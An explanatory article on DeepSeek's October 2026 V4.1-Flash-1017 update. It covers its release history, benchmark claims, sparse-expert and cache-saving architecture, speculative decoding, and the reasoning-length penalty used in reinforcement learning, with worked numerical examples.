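# DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017: the October 2026 update, its shorter outputs, benchmark results and cost

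## What did DeepSeek release on October 17, 2026?

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 is a large language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It reads text and images and writes text, including computer code. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on October 17, 2026, as an update to V4.1-Flash, which it had launched on September 10. The new model (from here on, the October version) replaced the old one (the September version) on DeepSeek's website, in its app and on its API, or application programming interface, which lets other people's software send requests to a model for a fee.

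DeepSeek is a startup in Hangzhou. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Rolls Out Faster, Cheaper AI Model, Opens Search Tools to Developers* (2026) describes it as known for low-cost alternatives to the American chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026), a Bloomberg report, names Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai among DeepSeek's Chinese rivals.

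In its announcement, DeepSeek (2026) claimed "stronger benchmark performance, faster task completion, and shorter outputs than the previous version". It called this "a Pareto improvement in performance and cost", meaning that the model scores higher, costs less per task, or both, and is worse on neither.

Developers call the October version in the same way and pay the same rates as before, according to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), which records changes to its API. So if a given task now costs less, it is because the model completes it with less text.

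DeepSeek backed the first claim with a table of eleven test scores but was vaguer about the other two. Riley (2026), in *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster*, quotes the model card (the description that accompanies the downloadable files) as saying that the update "reduces task execution time and output length", and notes that DeepSeek did not say by how much. The announcement includes a chart of score against cost per task, but only for one coding test.

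### Tokens, agents and harnesses

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepSeek charges separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes, called output tokens. V4.1-Flash is a reasoning model, so it can write out its working before it answers, sometimes at far greater length than the answer itself. All of that working counts as output, though a user may never look at it.

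The vLLM project maintains open-source software for running language models. Its guide to this model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, warns that if a request has a tight output limit, the model may use all of it on reasoning and return no answer. Users can turn reasoning off or adjust it with a setting called reasoning effort, which runs from 1 to 100. DeepSeek's API offers it at three levels: low (50), high (75) and max (100).

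"Shorter outputs" could mean less reasoning, shorter answers, or both. DeepSeek did not specify which in its announcement. The difference doesn't affect the bill, since reasoning and answer tokens cost the same, but it probably matters to people who read the answers.

The update is mainly aimed at agents, which work through a task in many steps, whereas a chatbot gives advice in one reply. To fix a bug in a large program, for example, an agent opens the files, tries a change, runs the program's tests, reads the error message and tries again, perhaps for dozens of steps. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) similarly describes the target as an agent that plans a project, writes code, calls tools and keeps revising until the result works. Output length matters more for an agent than in a chat because the model writes something at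 every step, and much of that text becomes input to the next step.

A model only produces text. Separate software, called a harness or, by some developers, a scaffold, runs the commands it writes, returns the results to the model and keeps track of the job. Examples include DeepSeek's own DeepSeek Harness, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. DeepSeek says it optimised the October version for DeepSeek Harness and for two products from the Chinese internet company Tencent, the coding assistant CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy, a desktop agent for office work. Yicai Global reports that DeepSeek tuned the model for DeepSeek Harness during training. DeepSeek also asks users of its harness to upgrade to version 0.2.1-rc.1 or later.

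A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. For example, DeepSeek reports that the October version solves 77% of the software engineering tasks in DeepSWE v1.1. An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness. DeepSeek ran DeepSWE in the Mini-SWE-V2 harness and another test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in Claude Code, and other harnesses could have produced different scores.

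### The releases of 2026

The October version was DeepSeek's sixth model release in six months. The change log gives the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Release | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| April 24 | V4 preview | First public versions of V4-Pro and V4-Flash |
| July 31 | V4-Flash-0731 | Official version of V4-Flash, in public beta on the API |
| August 13 | V4-Pro | General release of the larger V4 model |
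| August 21 | V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | Experimental V4-Flash that could also read images |
| September 10 | V4.1-Flash | First model on a new architecture, with image reading built in |
| October 17 | V4.1-Flash-1017 | New weights for V4.1-Flash |

In DeepSeek's model names, the number after the V gives the generation, and four digits at the end give the month and day of an update, so 1017 means October 17. DeepSeek has used date suffixes for years, as in V3-0324 and R1-0528, both from 2025.

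DeepSeek calls the larger model of a generation "Pro" and the smaller one "Flash". When it released the V4 preview, DeepSeek said V4-Pro had 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and V4-Flash had 284 billion. It described Flash as the fast and economical choice. Osawa's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* similarly calls V4.1-Flash DeepSeek's "affordable lightweight model".

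V4.1-Flash is lightweight only in relative terms. Its main network has 552 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash, although it uses only a small fraction of them for any one token. Larger models are not always better, either. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reported that V4-Flash-0731, which DeepSeek made only by training the existing Flash model further, overtook the larger V4-Pro on independent tests.

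When DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, it cited tests by several parties in which the new model beat the larger V4-Pro on performance, cost and speed. It said that from September 14 it would redirect all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro was ready. DeepSeek later reversed that decision, and according to its change log V4-Pro stays available "in response to user demand", so news stories from that week about the end of V4-Pro are out of date. As of November 13, the log listed no V4.1-Pro, and V4.1-Flash, billed as the smallest model of a new family, was the only member of that family listed.

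### What changed and what stayed the same

DeepSeek changed only the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine what it writes in response to a given input. According to vLLM, the October version has the same architecture (the layout of the calculations), configuration file, tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) and prompt encoding (the format in which software passes a conversation to the model) as the September version. Someone who runs the model on their own machines can start either version with the same command, changing only the model's name.

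DeepSeek did not change the tokenizer, so token counts for the two versions are directly comparable, and fewer tokens means less text. A new tokenizer that packed more text into each token could have lowered the counts without shortening the outputs. The architecture is also unchanged, so each token takes roughly the same amount of computation as before. On the same hardware and under the same load, most of any gain in speed should therefore come from writing less or taking fewer steps. DeepSeek may also have changed its servers at the same time, which would speed up its API independently of the model.

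DeepSeek most likely produced the new weights by doing more post-training on the same base model. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict a vast quantity of text. Post-training then shapes how it behaves, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that earn more reward. DeepSeek says in its announcement that the model "uses reinforcement learning with self-feedback" to get better at building whole projects, and only five weeks separate the two releases. However, DeepSeek doesn't confirm this explanation in its change log, where it states that it kept the architecture and size and redid only the post-training for V4-Flash-0731 but makes no such statement about the October version.

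DeepSeek calls the result a "minor update" in the model card but reports "substantial improvements across benchmarks" in the change log. Its own figure on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 31.2 to 42.3. Osawa reported that the model was making a big splash in the industry. These descriptions are compatible if "minor" refers to the engineering. vLLM also uses the phrase "minor update", clearly meaning that operators have nothing to rebuild.

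DeepSeek claims that its October 2026 update raised scores while shortening outputs. When the company updated its R1 reasoning model in May 2025, scores also rose, but the change log warned that complex tasks might use more tokens than before. Improving both at once is more surprising, so the claim deserves checking.

### The published weights

DeepSeek put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, under the MIT licence, and also posted them on ModelScope, a similar site. The licence lets anyone download, modify and run the model, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, which covered the September release under the same terms. TechNode reports that the October release also includes code for running the model and instructions for deploying it.

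DeepSeek calls this an open-source release. "Open weights" is more exact, because that term covers the finished model but not necessarily the data and training code used to produce it. People are allowed to run the model, but its size makes that difficult. The September files take up roughly 511 gigabytes, and the vLLM project expects the October version to need the same space, which suits data-centre machines and is far too much for a laptop.

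The open weights help outside testers check DeepSeek's claims. The API name deepseek-flash now points to the October version, but the September weights remain available for download, and vLLM still lists them for people who need to reproduce earlier results. A tester with enough hardware can run both versions on the same machines, with the same harness and tasks, and compare how many tokens each uses.

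### The search and fetch APIs

DeepSeek opened two other services on the same day, and some news reports covered them together with the model. The Search API takes a query and returns up to 50 ranked web results. The Fetch API takes one web page's address and returns the page's content as Markdown, a plain-text format that language models handle well. Both run on the search engine DeepSeek built for its own products, which it says serves hundreds of millions of requests a day. Each costs $0.75 per 1,000 calls.

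These are separate products from V4.1-Flash-1017 and are billed separately. Developers can use the model without them, and the claim about lower cost at unchanged prices applies only to the model. A developer whose agent searches the web often will pay search fees on top of the token bill. DeepSeek initially waived those fees for API customers who searched from within DeepSeek Harness, Claude Code or Codex, and billing was set to start on October 31 at 16:00 UTC. On November 13, it let developers turn on web search and link reading inside ordinary requests to deepseek-flash, so the model can look things up itself while answering. The change log entry for that day lists new services around the model but no new weights.

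## Why is the model fast and cheap to run for its size?

V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network but uses only about 8 billion of them on each token it reads and 16 billion on each token it writes. It also stores very little data about the text it has already read. DeepSeek explains how in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report released with the September version. The explanation also applies to the October version, which has the same architecture.

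A language model runs in two phases. In prefill, it reads the input, and the chips can process thousands of tokens at once because all the text is already available. In decode, it writes the output one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. Decode tends to be slow even when it involves little arithmetic, because the chips must fetch billions of parameters from memory at every step and spend much of the time waiting for them.

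Agents read far more than they write. They take in files, error messages and web pages, and often write only a short command in response. DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash mainly for this kind of work.

### Mixture of experts

Each token the model writes passes through 40 layers. Each layer first runs an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward step, which processes that token alone. Most of a large model's parameters are in the feed-forward steps.

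V4.1-Flash splits each feed-forward step into many small networks called experts. Every layer has 384 "routed" experts, and a small component called a router scores them for each token and picks six. One shared expert also processes every token. Training determines which tokens go to which routed experts, so the term "expert" is a bit misleading, since nobody assigns them subjects such as law or chemistry.

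The published dimensions imply that each expert has about 35 million parameters. Each of the 40 layers has 385 experts, so the experts hold about 545 billion parameters in total, nearly the whole main network. A token uses seven experts in each layer, or about 10 billion parameters across all 40 layers. Attention and the other parts that every token uses bring the total per token to about 16 billion, or 3% of the network.

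This saves computation but not storage. The next token may need any of the experts, so the server must keep them all loaded. A company with many users can spread that cost across them, while someone running the model alone pays for all of it.

The older V4-Flash was also a mixture of experts. It used 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters per token, according to DeepSeek's report on that generation, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). So V4.1-Flash does somewhat more computation than its predecessor for each token it writes, but less to read its input.

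### Reading with half the network

In an ordinary model, the input has to pass through every layer. When the model generates a new token, each layer uses data that it computed while processing the earlier tokens. If the input skipped a layer, that layer would lack this data.

DeepSeek's solution, which it calls a causal encoder-decoder, builds on an earlier design called YOCO. The first 20 layers form the encoder and the last 20 form the decoder. The decoder gets its long-range data about earlier text directly from the encoder's final output, through a calculation that takes little compute. This lets most input tokens stop after layer 20, so reading uses 8 billion active parameters. Output tokens go through all 40 layers and use 16 billion.

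However, every layer also uses detailed data on the most recent 128 tokens, and this data has to come from the layer's own processing. Rebuilding it exactly would mean running the last 2,560 input tokens through the decoder (128 for each of 20 layers). DeepSeek runs only the last 128, which gives an approximation. It reports a negligible effect on response quality, and it simulated the shortcut during post-training so that the model could adapt to it.

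DeepSeek says this nearly halves the computation in prefill. SGLang, a program for running language models, uses the same shortcut, limiting the decoder's work to the end of the prompt (LMSYS, 2026).

A rough calculation shows how much the split matters. A model performs about two operations (one multiplication and one addition) per active parameter per token. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 new tokens and writes 10,000:

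- Reading takes 100,000 × 2 × 8 billion = 1.6 × 10^15 operations.
- Writing takes 10,000 × 2 × 16 billion = 0.32 × 10^15 operations.

The total is about 1.9 × 10^15, compared with 3.5 × 10^15 if every token used 16 billion parameters. The table also covers the reverse case, a fairly short prompt followed by very long reasoning.

| Task | V4.1-Flash | If all tokens used 16 billion parameters | V4-Flash (13 billion) |
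|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens in, 10,000 out | 1.9 × 10^15 | 3.5 × 10^15 | 2.9 × 10^15 |
| 10,000 tokens in, 100,000 out | 3.4 × 10^15 | 3.5 × 10^15 | 2.9 × 10^15 |

V4.1-Flash needs about a third fewer operations than V4-Flash on the first task, despite being nearly twice the size, but it needs more on the second. The encoder-decoder split saves almost no computation when the model writes a long chain of reasoning about a short question.

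These figures leave out the computation for attention, which depends on the length of the preceding text, and the time spent moving data between memory and processors and between chips. Both matter a lot for long texts, and much of DeepSeek's design is meant to reduce them.

### Keeping less in the cache

In attention, the model compares the current token with earlier ones and draws information from those that match best. For this it needs two sets of numbers for each earlier token, a key (what to match against) and a value (what to pass on). These don't change as the text grows, so the server stores them in the KV cache. Without this cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for every token it wrote.

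As a text gets longer, both the cache and the number of comparisons grow. DeepSeek limits the comparisons by making attention sparse. Each layer attends to all of the last 128 tokens. To reach further back, all layers except the first two also use at most 512 cache entries from the whole text. A small scoring component, the indexer, selects the most relevant entries.

The indexer itself still has to search the text, so DeepSeek cut that work too. Many layers simply reuse an earlier layer's selection. In the decoder, the first layer scans everything and draws up a shortlist of up to 16,384 positions, and later layers that make a fresh selection search only the shortlist. DeepSeek calculates that going from 4,000 tokens of context to one million, a 256-fold increase, adds only a quarter to the operations needed for each written token. (It counts low-precision operations as cheaper.)

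DeepSeek shrinks the cache by having layers share it. Only four of the 40 layers create their own long-range entries, three in the encoder and one in the decoder, and the rest read from those. Those three encoder layers also merge every two tokens into one entry. Each token therefore adds 2.5 entries to the cache, with half an entry in each of the three encoder layers and one in the decoder layer.

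Finally, DeepSeek stores these entries at low precision. Each number takes four bits, and small groups of numbers share a scaling factor. An entry holds 512 numbers for attention and 128 for the indexer, which take up 356 bytes including the scaling factors. At 2.5 entries per token, that makes 890 bytes, the figure DeepSeek gives.

A history of 100,000 tokens takes up 89 megabytes in V4.1-Flash, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needed and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed. At the first model's rate, it would take about 39 gigabytes, a large part of the memory on a data-centre chip.

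Such heavy compression could make the model worse at using long texts. DeepSeek applied the four-bit rounding during training and reports only a marginal loss. It kept the data for the most recent 128 tokens at eight bits because rounding did more harm there. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long documents, the V4.1-Flash base model (before post-training) scored 45.2, compared with 44.7 for V4-Flash and 51.5 for the much larger V4-Pro. This is mildly reassuring, but V4.1-Flash is bigger than V4-Flash and was trained on more data, which could hide some damage from the smaller cache.

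Other hosts may not get the full saving. vLLM reports room for about 20 million tokens in 38.5 GiB of cache on each H200 chip, or roughly 2,000 bytes per token. It recommends an eight-bit cache for some newer Nvidia chips, and a similar setting on the H200 may explain the difference.

### Why agents gain most from a small cache

An agent's harness normally sends the model the whole history of the job at every step. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the history grows to 100,000 tokens. Without a cache, the model would have to process the history from the beginning at each step, for a total of 2.55 million tokens, whereas with a cache it processes each of the 100,000 tokens once.

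The cache only helps if it is still there at the agent's next step, which may come several minutes later, when a test finishes, or the next day, when the user returns. The chips' fast memory is too scarce to hold idle histories that long, so DeepSeek moves them to solid-state drives. Storing and transferring them are then major costs of running agents. DeepSeek said in its September announcement that charges for reusing cached text often make up a large share of an agent's bill.

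V4.1-Flash needs about an eighth of the drive space V4-Flash needed for the same histories. Half of that improvement comes from a change in what DeepSeek stores on the drives. With the V4 models, detailed data about the most recent tokens took up nearly half the space, although it was useful only for minutes. DeepSeek now holds that data briefly in the servers' ordinary memory and keeps only the long-range cache on the drives, for at least 72 hours. If someone resumes a job after the short-lived data has expired, the model reprocesses the last 128 tokens to rebuild it approximately.

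Someone who asks a chatbot one short question benefits very little from this. A 1,000-token conversation takes up less than a megabyte of cache in V4.1-Flash and under four megabytes in V4-Flash, and both amounts are tiny compared with the hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

### Looking up common phrases

V4.1-Flash has another 196 billion parameters outside its main network, in what DeepSeek calls Engram, a memory that works more like a dictionary than a neural network.

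*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary language models waste computation on names and stock phrases. When a familiar name spans several tokens, the model uses several of its early layers to work out what the name refers to. The result rarely changes, so the model could look it up in a table instead.

At two of its layers, V4.1-Flash converts each sequence formed by the last two, three and four tokens of the text into addresses in a large table, then adds the numbers stored there to its own processing. Those numbers can be wrong for the context, since a phrase may have several meanings and unrelated phrases sometimes share an address. The model therefore also computes a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the retrieved material is added. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), a study of the memory in V4.1-Flash, describes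 the examples of gating in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* as showing that gates open for names and fixed phrases.

For each token, the model fetches only about 12,000 of the 196 billion numbers in its tables. Their addresses depend only on the text, so the server can work them out in advance and fetch the numbers while the chips process earlier layers. The tables can therefore be kept in ordinary memory, which is cheaper than the memory on the chips. When Cheng, Tian and colleagues moved a table of 100 billion parameters to ordinary memory, the model slowed by less than 3%.

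Engram improves the model's performance for the same amount of computation, but doesn't directly make it faster. Cheng, Tian and colleagues compared two 27-billion-parameter models that used equal computation, one with Engram and one with additional experts in its place. The Engram model scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. In smaller experiments, they found that models did best when Engram's tables held 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive on any one token. DeepSeek gave the tables slightly more in V4.1-Flash, about 27%.

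### Drafting several tokens at once

The remaining bottleneck is that decode produces one token per pass through the model. DeepSeek gets around this with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. Checking tokens is much faster than generating them because the guesses already exist, so the large model can process them in parallel, as it does with input.

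DeepSeek's version is called DSpark, and *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. In V4.1-Flash, a drafter with three layers proposes five tokens. The main model then calculates its own probability for each one and checks them from left to right. It accepts a token if its probability is at least as high as the drafter's. Otherwise it accepts the token only some of the time. For example, if the drafter gave a token a probability of 0.8 and the main model gives it 0.4, the token is accepted half the time. At the first rejection, the main model discards the rest of the draft and adds its own token.

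This rule gives every possible output exactly the probability it would have without a drafter. Speculative decoding therefore saves time with no loss of quality, unlike the approximations in the cache.

Guessing five tokens at once can produce nonsense. If the text could continue with either "of course" or "no problem", a drafter that picks each word separately may guess "of problem". DSpark adds a small component that adjusts each guess to fit the one before. It also estimates how likely each guess is to be accepted. When the servers are busy, it sends only the likelier guesses for checking, because every rejected token uses capacity that could have served another user.

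In live traffic on the V4-Flash preview, DSpark generated text 60–85% faster for each user than DeepSeek's earlier system, which drafted one token, at the same total server output. That test predates V4.1-Flash, so the gain may differ on the newer model. The gain also depends on the task. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a small model from another developer, with drafts of seven tokens, each round yielded an average of 5.1 tokens for code but only 3.5 for open-ended chat. The V4.1-Flash speed benchmarks in vLLM's guide are based on an assumed yield of about 3.5 tokens per round.

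### What this means for the October version

The September version also has all of these mechanisms, so they can't explain why the October version would be cheaper to use. The cost per token should be about the same, although vLLM hasn't repeated its speed measurements with the new weights.

Drafting could slightly change the speed per token. DeepSeek trains the drafter alongside the main model during post-training, so the October weights may well include a new drafter, and the main model may accept more or fewer of its proposed tokens.

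Any larger saving has to come from using fewer tokens or fewer steps. If the agent in the earlier calculation wrote 7,000 tokens instead of 10,000, it would need only 5% fewer operations, because most of them go into reading. But it would spend roughly 30% less time writing, which is the slow phase. Finishing in fewer steps would also reduce the text added to its history and the number of times that history has to be loaded.

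## How is the model trained to spend fewer tokens?

DeepSeek trained the September version with a reward that takes off points for every token of reasoning, up to a limit. The deduction per token depends on the effort level in the prompt, so one model learns to reason briefly at low effort and at length at high effort. DeepSeek documents this method only for the September version, and it doesn't explain in the October announcement why the new outputs are shorter.

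### Why training tends to lengthen reasoning

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt scores 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, whatever its length. On a hard problem, longer attempts tend to succeed more often because the model has more room to check a calculation or abandon a bad approach, so training favours them. On an easy problem, the extra text does little good, but it doesn't lower the score, so training doesn't push the model to stop early.

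*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) calls the result overthinking: models write needlessly long reasoning, which raises the cost without improving accuracy.

The obvious way to make a model spend fewer tokens is to reward brevity as well as correctness. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common formula, citing 2025 papers by Su and Cardie and by Arora and Zanette. A correct answer earns 1 − γ × length, where γ (gamma) is a small number, and a wrong answer earns 0. Simply combining the two rewards this way often makes models less accurate, which the paper attributes to a "dilution of length baseline" and a "difficulty-penalty mismatch".

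To see how dilution can arise, suppose γ takes off 0.1 for every 10,000 tokens. Two correct answers of 10,000 and 20,000 tokens then earn 0.9 and 0.8. Many RL methods compare each attempt with the average of its group, here 0.85, so training encourages the short answer and discourages the long one. If the group also contains two wrong answers that earn 0, the average drops to 0.425. Both correct answers are then well above average, and training encourages the long one almost as strongly as the short one.

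As for difficulty, a fixed price per token takes the most from hard problems, because they need the longest reasoning.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* raises another objection, that a penalty on the whole answer can't distinguish essential steps from redundant ones. Its method, SWAP, estimates how much each step raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer, and puts most of the penalty on the steps that contribute least. SWAP cut reasoning length by 56.3% on average and raised accuracy by 4.3% relative to the base model.

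So training can shorten reasoning and improve scores at once, as DeepSeek says it did in October. But SWAP compares the trained model with the same model before this round of training, so part of the accuracy gain may simply come from more training.

### DeepSeek's length penalty

DeepSeek penalises the whole answer, but varies the price with the requested effort. It adds a line to the start of the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) stating the effort level. During training, the model attempts each problem several times at each of a limited number of effort levels. Each attempt's reward includes this term:

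length penalty = −min{C_max, k(b) × ℓ / L_norm}

The symbols have these meanings:

- b is the effort level.
- ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens in the attempt.
- L_norm is a reference length, so ℓ / L_norm is the length as a multiple of it.
- k(b) is the price of reasoning at effort b, meaning the points an attempt of the reference length loses.
- C_max is the most that any attempt can lose. The "min" picks the smaller of the two amounts.

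The price falls as the requested effort rises:

k(b) = k0 × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

Here b_min is the lowest effort level used in training, k0 is the penalty at that level, and τ (tau) controls how quickly the penalty falls as effort rises. Each time the effort goes up by τ, the penalty drops to about 37% of its previous value. DeepSeek sets τ in proportion to the average gap between the training levels. It gives the formulas but not the values of the constants.

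The penalty counts only reasoning tokens, so a long-winded final answer costs the model nothing under this formula.

DeepSeek compares rewards only among attempts at the same problem and the same effort level. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and the difference, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If low-effort and high-effort attempts shared a group, the low-effort ones would often score below average simply because they are penalized more per token and have less room to get the answer right.

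This example uses invented constants: k0 = 0.2, b_min = 25, τ = 25, L_norm = 10,000 and C_max = 0.5. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 before the deduction, and the model solves a problem twice at each effort level, once in 10,000 reasoning tokens and once in 20,000.

| Effort | Price k(b) | Deduction for 10,000 tokens | Deduction for 20,000 tokens | Advantages (short, long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
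| 25 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 | +0.100, −0.100 |
| 50 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.147 | +0.037, −0.037 |
| 75 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.054 | +0.014, −0.014 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 | +0.005, −0.005 |

At effort 25, the two answers receive rewards of 0.8 and 0.6. The average is 0.7, so their advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. At effort 100, the same answers receive almost equal rewards, so training does little to make one more likely than the other.

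This depends on how DeepSeek scales the rewards. Some versions of group-based RL also divide each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. With two correct answers, this division would give +1 and −1 at every effort level, erasing the difference between levels. DeepSeek describes only subtracting the average in its description of the method, but an appendix mentions that "subgroup reward normalization" affects how strongly training acts.

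The penalty matters most when all the attempts in a group have the same outcome. Suppose instead that the model makes four attempts at effort 25, two correct and two wrong, with one short and one long attempt of each kind. If wrong answers earn 0 before the deduction, the correct ones get advantages of +0.6 and +0.4 and the wrong ones −0.4 and −0.6. Training still encourages the long correct answer, but less than the short one. This is the dilution effect again, but here it seems useful because it puts the most pressure for brevity on problems the model already solves every time.

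DeepSeek's formula also penalizes length in wrong answers, which *Think Dense, Not Long* exempts. When every attempt at a problem fails, the shortest one gets the highest reward, so the model may learn to give up early on problems that are currently too hard for it. That could be reasonable at low effort. At high effort, the penalty per token is small, so the incentive to give up is much weaker.

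The cap, C_max, keeps length from outweighing correctness. With the constants above, a correct answer always gets a reward of at least 0.5 and a wrong one gets at most 0, regardless of length. The drawback is that the length penalty stops growing once it reaches the cap. At effort 25 that happens at 25,000 tokens, so an answer of 60,000 tokens gets the same penalty as one of 30,000.

### Why the price falls exponentially

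DeepSeek justifies the shape of k(b) with a simple model of diminishing returns. Let p(ℓ) be the probability that the model has solved a given problem after ℓ reasoning tokens. The best place to stop is where one more token adds exactly as much to the chance of success as it costs:

p′(ℓ) = k(b) / L_norm

The left side is the gain in probability from one more token. DeepSeek assumes that this gain shrinks exponentially, as a × exp(−ℓ / s), where a is the gain from the first token and s controls how slowly the gains fade. Putting that into the equation and taking logarithms gives the preferred length:

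ℓ* = s × ln(a × L_norm / k0) + (s / τ) × (b − b_min)

The effort b appears only in the last term, so each extra point of effort adds the same number of tokens to the preferred length. This would make the setting easy to use.

If s is 5,000 and the model would eventually solve the problem given unlimited tokens (which makes a equal to 1/5,000), the earlier constants produce these results:

| Effort | Preferred length | Chance of solving the problem |
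|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11,500 tokens | 90% |
| 50 | 16,500 tokens | 96% |
| 75 | 21,500 tokens | 98.6% |
| 100 | 26,500 tokens | 99.5% |

Without a penalty, the equation describes the tendency towards longer reasoning. Each extra token always adds a little to the chance of success, so the preferred length is unlimited and the equation has no solution.

DeepSeek presents this as a rough motivation for the formula and doesn't claim that real lengths must follow a straight line. The effort instruction may change the model's whole approach to a problem, agents take varying numbers of turns, and the calculation doesn't hold once an attempt reaches the cap.

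### What extra effort buys

DeepSeek measured the September version at effort levels from 25 to 100. The model used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens at 100 as at 25.

| Test | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.4% | 90.6% |

More than half of the gain in the reasoning average came from MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition mathematics problems, where the score rose from 25.3% to 65.6% as the average response grew from 29,100 tokens to 86,100. The other seven benchmarks improved by an average of less than five points. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gained only 1.3 points. Yet output length at least doubled on all eight benchmarks, so on some kinds of question most of the extra tokens did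 very little to raise the score.

DeepSeek reports that efforts between 60 and 80 recover most of the accuracy of the maximum setting with less than half the tokens. The final step up to 100 made agents' outputs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long, with marginal improvements. Most of the increase in length therefore comes near the top of the scale, unlike in the simplified model, where length rises in a straight line. If length rose evenly from 40% of the maximum at effort 25, efforts of 60 to 80 would use about 68–84% of the maximum.

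For agents, a higher effort setting increases output length more reliably than it improves scores, and the gain depends on the harness. DeepSeek tested two agent benchmarks in three harnesses each. Higher effort always produced more tokens, but in most of the six combinations the score levelled off or dipped at some intermediate setting. On DeepSWE, Claude Code used comparatively few extra tokens as effort rose and gained little. The Minimal mode of DeepSeek Harness, which gives the model a single command-line tool, started with the lowest score and gained the most, but it also used the most extra tokens.

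According to vLLM, DeepSeek's published scores come from effort 100, the model's most expensive setting, with an output limit of at least 256,000 tokens.

### The same label can mean different efforts

DeepSeek's API and the open-source prompt encoder, which vLLM uses, attach different names to the same numbers:

| Effort value | Name in DeepSeek's API | Name in the open-source encoder |
|---|---|---|
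| 25 | none | low |
| 50 | low | high |
| 75 | high | xhigh |
| 100 | max | max |

A developer who tunes an application at "high" on DeepSeek's API and then moves it to their own servers will get effort 50 instead of 75, unless they change the setting. The outputs will probably be shorter and somewhat less accurate, and the developer could mistakenly blame the hosting software. vLLM recommends sending the effort as a number, and accepts any whole number from 1 to 100. By default, it runs the model with reasoning on at effort 50.

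DeepSeek trained the model on only a few effort levels, but reports that intermediate values not used in training produce outputs of intermediate length.

### Other parts of training that affect length

DeepSeek says model merging improved both performance and token efficiency, which is how much the model achieves with a given number of tokens. It runs RL separately in different harnesses or configurations, merges the resulting models, and starts the next round from the merged model. Merging usually means averaging the models' weights in some way. An agent might learn to search files efficiently in one run and to test its work properly in another, and the merged model can retain some of both skills. DeepSeek doesn't report how many tokens merging alone saves.

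The last stage of post-training is on-policy distillation, in which more than 40 specialised teacher models train a single student. The student writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the relevant teacher. The student can pick up its teachers' habits this way, including how long they reason before answering.

DeepSeek also had to avoid making the model brief by accident. It starts a training step as soon as enough attempts have finished, without waiting for the slowest. Short attempts finish first, so the early batches contain too many of them, and a model trained on them may learn to write too little whether or not brevity helps. DeepSeek limits how many attempts from each dataset can run at once, which helps control the mix. It can also discard short attempts that finish early, until the batches settle into a normal range of lengths.

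For teams of agents, DeepSeek penalises time instead of reasoning length. It estimates how long each piece of work takes from the number of tokens and the time spent running tools, then adds up the times along the longest chain of steps that had to happen in sequence. If two agents work side by side for five and eight minutes, only the eight minutes count. A team can therefore earn a better reward by finishing sooner, even if it generates more tokens in total.

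### What might have shortened the October outputs?

DeepSeek connects reinforcement learning with self-feedback to building whole projects, not to output length. In the Chinese version of the announcement, it says slightly more directly that "we" shortened running time and output length while improving performance. That wording suggests a deliberate effort, but DeepSeek doesn't describe the method.

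A change in the effort labels is unlikely to explain the shorter outputs. vLLM's guide to the October version lists the same API values as DeepSeek's September report, and the prompt format hasn't changed. But the new weights may respond differently to the same number. If the October version at effort 100 behaves roughly like the September version at 90, its outputs at "max" will be shorter even if it reasons no more efficiently. A fair test would compare the two versions at several effort levels.

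DeepSeek may also have raised the penalty on reasoning tokens. In the example above, doubling k0 would cut the preferred length by about 3,500 tokens at every effort level, which is 30% at effort 25 and 13% at effort 100. But the chance of solving the problem would also fall, from 90% to 80% at effort 25 and from 99.5% to 99% at effort 100. So in DeepSeek's own model, a stricter penalty alone can't both shorten outputs and raise scores.

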